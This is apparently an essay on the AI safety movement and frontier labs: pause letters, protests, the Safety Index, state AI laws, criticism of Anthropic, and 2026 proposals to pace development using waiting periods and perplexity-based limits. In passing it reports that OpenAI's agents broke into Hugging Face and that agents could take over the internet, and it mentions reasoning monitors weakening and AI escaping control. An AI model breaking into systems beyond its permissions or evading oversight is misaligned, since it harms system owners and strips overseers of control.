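No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. That was already OpenAI's schedule rather than a concession to the letter. Musk had set up xAI that month. Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. The letter also had no means of enforcement, so a developer that paused would have had to trust every rival to do the same.

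The developers were much more willing to agree that AI was dangerous. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. The statement was easy to sign because it committed them to nothing, but it made the risk much harder for politicians to dismiss. MIRI listed it among the events that had changed its mind about appealing to the public.

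Altman later became less comfortable with this kind of language and, after a week of violence, wrote a blog post asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and other AI executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

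In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. None of the three laboratory heads who had signed the 2023 sentence signed this statement. Their companies kept trying to automate AI research, the most likely route to superintelligence.

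### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, which the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, campaigns for a treaty that would stop the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show how to make them safe. Its protests have mostly been small. In June 2025 about 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They said that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing any safety information about it broke the promises the company had made in Seoul.

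Two months later, 60 British members of parliament made the same accusation in an open letter organised by PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The protest had turned a technical complaint about a missing document into a political one, but Google had already published its safety report by then, so the campaign can't be credited with the report's publication.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. He continued for about a month. Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers did too.

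Neither company agreed. The following January, an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. His answer was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the strike prompted it. The condition also made it easy to say, since no developer expected every country to join.

### The AI Safety Index

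Ratings use a milder kind of pressure, by inviting the public, investors and job applicants to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Its staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents, and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas:

- risk assessment
- current harms
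- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for controlling AGI or superintelligence
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it has published its whistleblowing policy. The panel gives American school grades, and the overall grade is their average. The first three editions produced these results:

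| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Z.ai | D | F | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | not graded | D− |

No company scored above a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition, although several expected to build AGI within a few years.

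The rankings changed in July 2026, when Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed, with Mistral in last place. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually dropping their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

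Critics say the index rewards companies more for what they disclose than for how they behave. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI got credit for being the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy in full, though a published policy doesn't show how managers treat employees who complain. Only a year earlier, OpenAI had been using exit agreements to silence former employees.

The criticism is partly fair. Some indicators measure behaviour, such as how well a company's models perform on safety tests, and graders cannot credit work that outsiders cannot see. But a developer can raise its grade quickly by publishing documents, so a rise like Meta's may reflect better documentation.

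The panel of graders has included campaigners such as Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode. But other raters have reached similar conclusions. In July 2025 SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%, and rated no company better than "weak".

### The fight over SB 1047

Safety organisations made their most ambitious attempt at legislation in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. CAIS's political arm and Encode sponsored the bill together with Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy.

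The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state could have sued a developer that failed to do so.

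OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make the rules and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of the state. Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, but OpenAI opposed the first serious American attempt at regulation.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers supported the bill.

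The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

### The laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53. In the meantime, he had sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Anthropic. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and no general duty to prevent critical harms. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead.

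New York's RAISE Act was similarly narrowed. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. From January 2027, developers with revenue above $500 million a year will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes such laws. The group chose Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, as its first target when he ran for Congress.

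Illinois revived one of SB 1047's main ideas with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted that month. The audits start in 2028. Auditors will face the problem Ajeya Cotra described, because nobody has yet agreed what a developer must prove to pass.

MIRI had predicted that politics would weaken safety laws, and it did in California and New York. But these laws have changed what developers must do more clearly than any letter or protest has. Large developers that operate in California must now publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a company for violating its own. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its framework by releasing a new programming model. OpenAI denied the accusation, which would have had no legal force before 2026.

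But Congress could override these laws. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a renewed push to do so in late 2025. In October 2026 someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) did not think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law.

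Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) found this unconvincing. He wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people in Washington take a bill circulated by a company as what the company is asking for, so Anthropic had signalled that it would settle for very little.

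### "Not a safe AI company"

The leak came at a bad time for Anthropic's relations with the safety movement. Jacob Coxon, one of its researchers, had resigned in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which argued that the company was racing to be the first to build self-improving AI despite warning that it could escape human control. It also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

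The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition in signing the statement. But in its newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that CAIS had led the effort, and counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges CAIS made in support of the statement: that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, had dropped its promise to pause, and had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

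The signers include the leaders of the Future of Life Institute, MIRI, PauseAI and the Midas Project, as well as the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Such a wide coalition could agree that Anthropic was not to be trusted but could hardly agree on what it should do instead, so the statement contains no demand that Anthropic could meet. The campaign against OpenAI's exit agreements did have such a demand, and it quickly succeeded.

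The next day Soares, now MIRI's president, made a fuller argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). AI leaders say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares was unsure whether this could justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he was sure that anyone who accepts the excuse must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it necessary. He thought Amodei was failing to do this. When a television interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill everyone, Amodei changed the subject, then said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

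On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that improves itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a developer could be careful and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson was answering Anthropic's critics in general and did not address the three charges.

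Amodei had defended the company's record in more detail a month earlier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and had turned away business from companies under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost it money. Anthropic's reply to Coxon in September was weaker. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed the promise to pause from that policy.

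Defenders of Anthropic object that campaigners are punishing the developer that cooperates most. It supported SB 53 and gave METR's staff access to its internal data, and its critics attacked it by quoting its own warnings. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to admit nothing. The online essay *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues more broadly that hostility over AI can itself lead to conflict and then catastrophe. The 2013 race model supports this for hostility between developers, but it isn't obvious that a campaign against Anthropic makes developers more hostile to each other.

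Driving Anthropic out of the race might not help either. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, argues that removing any single company would slow AI development by less than 10%. Its researchers and computing power would go to its rivals, and the most safety-conscious laboratory would lose its voice in politics. This is a strong argument against closing Anthropic, but the statement's signers did not ask for that.

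The critics have a good answer to the charge that they discourage cooperation. If they spare whichever developer is most careful, that developer only needs to stay slightly more careful than the others. Criticism also seems to have worked on Anthropic before. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the accusation that Anthropic had hidden clauses in its severance agreements forbidding former staff to criticise it, and that it backed down only after the public outcry over OpenAI's.

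Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could be the best available developer and still not be good enough. The Safety Index supports this view, since it ranked Anthropic first in each of its first three editions but never gave it more than a C+. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the institute that publishes the index, both signed the statement. Investors were less worried, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares ended their first day about 17% higher. They later fell well below the offer price, but no evidence links the fall to the statement.

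## 2026: the leading laboratories ask to be slowed down

In the summer of 2026, while campaigners were attacking the leading laboratories for racing, the laboratories' leaders and staff began asking governments to develop ways of slowing AI down. By November they were proposing specific delays and limits, but none had become law by early December.

### The calls from June to September

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company was already delegating much of its own development to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. A few days later, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks,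 biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Siegler (2026) reports in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Such a body would give every developer the same examiner, which METR could not do through separate agreements with each company.

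On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary, but weren't asking for an immediate one.

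By September some of the signers thought it had. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

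Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

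### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, who lists its main requirements. Developers would have to:

- assess the risks each time a frontier model starts training or internal use
- submit models to testing by the government or licensed testers, who could block both releases and internal training
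- give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's
- wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one
- stop training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it may use that model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic paused general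 releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Amodei called these steps experiments, so Anthropic can drop them.

### OpenAI's common limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on the same day. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult".

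Pachocki had given more detail eight days earlier. Developers would commit to a first limit and agree on what they had to achieve before crossing it. His example of such an achievement was finding a replacement for monitoring a model's written reasoning, a current practice that he expects to become less reliable.

| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's tests and thresholds | OpenAI's common limits |
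|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a delay | a new model is significantly more capable | a model is too dangerous for its safeguards | a model reaches the agreed limit |
| Who decides | the law | the government or licensed testers | developers, by agreement |
| How long it lasts | 60 to 90 days | until the safeguards are adequate | until researchers reach a milestone |
| What a developer must show | that it kept the model out of research on its successors | gains in safety that match the gains in capability | better ways to understand and monitor AI |

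The waiting period is the easiest of these to enforce, because an evaluator inside the company could check whether researchers were using the new model. But it ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned by then. OpenAI's limits could last much longer, but they depend on rivals agreeing that a milestone has been reached, and all of them would profit from agreeing.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

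To agree on a limit, developers need a measure of capability that they all accept. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki suggests using a model's perplexity before it is trained further to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is −ln p and p is the probability the model gave to that token.

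Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second. Its losses are 0.69 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or about 4, the same as for a choice between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss, for its models since GPT-3.5. It tested them on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The first column below comes from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two follow from it.

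| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's staff examined how quickly prediction was improving. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

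This is striking because scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But the new trend covers less than a year, and the test contains only code. Models may have improved less at predicting other kinds of text.

Companies also can't directly compare their published figures, because they divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 20 on the same passage. If one company splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other into 25, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, though both models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem.

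A more serious problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering helps a model solve harder problems but does not lower its perplexity. A developer at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning.

Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since he wants limits to use "other measurements" as well. Perplexity is probably a useful warning of new abilities but a poor basis for a limit on its own.

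Perplexity does have one advantage over compute, the measure legislators used in California's SB 1047. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who noted that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect that progress, which a limit on compute would miss.

### Reactions from critics, rivals and the government

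Many people worried about AI thought the November plans were too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* after reading about the 14-day wait (Häggström, 2026).

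In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model built by the *AI 2027* team to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". The estimates depend on one forecasting model of AI progress, but the reasoning is sound for any company that trains new AI models often.

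Rivals responded more favourably to Amodei's September call. According to Parekh, Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed it within hours, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed. The executives who backed the call did not have to give anything up to do so.

The Trump administration had mostly resisted binding rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". But Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence later recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November plan had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was trying to shape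 the rules to suit itself.

This charge has some merit. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and staff to write risk assessments, so the rules would burden it less than a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports, which would hurt Chinese competitors. But small companies would be exempt, and the waiting period would apply to Anthropic as soon as it trained a better model.

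Amodei also gave up two things that a company trying to capture its regulators would want. He wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. Amodei's positions are a clear improvement on the bill Anthropic drafted in October, which would have replaced much state law.

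### What a delay does to the leader

A delay that applies to every developer leaves the leader just as far ahead. Suppose again that a leader is three months ahead when its AI triples the pace of its research. In the three months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader does what would previously have taken nine months. If the law makes both wait 60 days before using their new models, both speed up two months later, and the gap is still nine months of work.

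If only the leader waits, its lead shrinks. It works at the old pace for two of the three months and at triple pace for one, so it does five months of work instead of nine. With a 14-day wait, it does about eight. In this example, Anthropic's experiment would therefore set it back by roughly a month of work, and the longer wait it recommends would set it back by four if nobody else joined in. This helps to explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself.

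OpenAI's limits would affect the order more. The leader would reach the limit first and stop, and the others would catch up if the next milestone took long enough. In the 2013 race model, close races are the most dangerous, so developers could be more tempted to cut corners once they were allowed to continue. The rules for passing a limit would need to be as strict as the limit.

Chinese developers would gain if they stayed outside any agreement. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculated is about as long as some estimates of China's lag. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, which would leave room for a four-month delay but not for the year or two he wants. A longer delay would need China's agreement or much stricter export controls.

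### Can a developer mean it while still racing?

A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. On this view, it makes sense to ask the government to restrict all developers at once. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would make the same request, so the request is weak evidence of sincerity.

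Some people at the companies are clearly sincere in asking to be slowed down. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He said this a few weeks before the company's public offering, when an employee had little to gain from such statements.

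The companies' actions are more mixed. OpenAI published data that helps its competitors judge its position, and in August it paused some model development. Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, which Amodei considers a long time when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Siegler reports less flattering explanations for the summer's pauses, including that the companies were short of computing power or wanted to control their spending before selling shares. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning it announced its delays, so investors evidently did not expect the delays to hurt the company much.

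Lobbying may be a better test of sincerity. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, complained in September that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Brockman, who now proposes limits on superintelligence, helped fund the political group that campaigned against Bores. If Brockman and Altman supported a bill that bound OpenAI, their proposal would be much more credible.

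Amodei's position also has a weakness. He says Anthropic's example encourages rivals to be careful, and that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that setting an example also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz drew attention to this because it means Anthropic could give up the lead and keep some of its influence. In response to demands for a full stop, Amodei says that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

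### What safety organisations had already asked for

Safety organisations had made most of these demands first. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, and MIRI wanted governments to be able to shut down dangerous projects. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to ban AI from improving itself without human involvement. SB 1047 would have required outside audits. METR had helped develop the idea of tying safeguards to capability thresholds before any leading laboratory adopted it.

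METR's influence is the easiest to demonstrate. Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted, and Anthropic then let its staff in. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that their finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast alarmed the industry shortly before Pachocki proposed common limits. Kahn also mentions the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a cause of alarm, so METR's finding was not the only one.

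The campaigns for a pause have a weaker claim to credit, because nothing published so far shows that they persuaded Amodei. He wrote in September that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He said the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face break-in had changed his mind. Still, a chief executive has reasons not to credit people who protest outside his office, and the campaigners may have made a slowdown easier to propose by talking about it for years.
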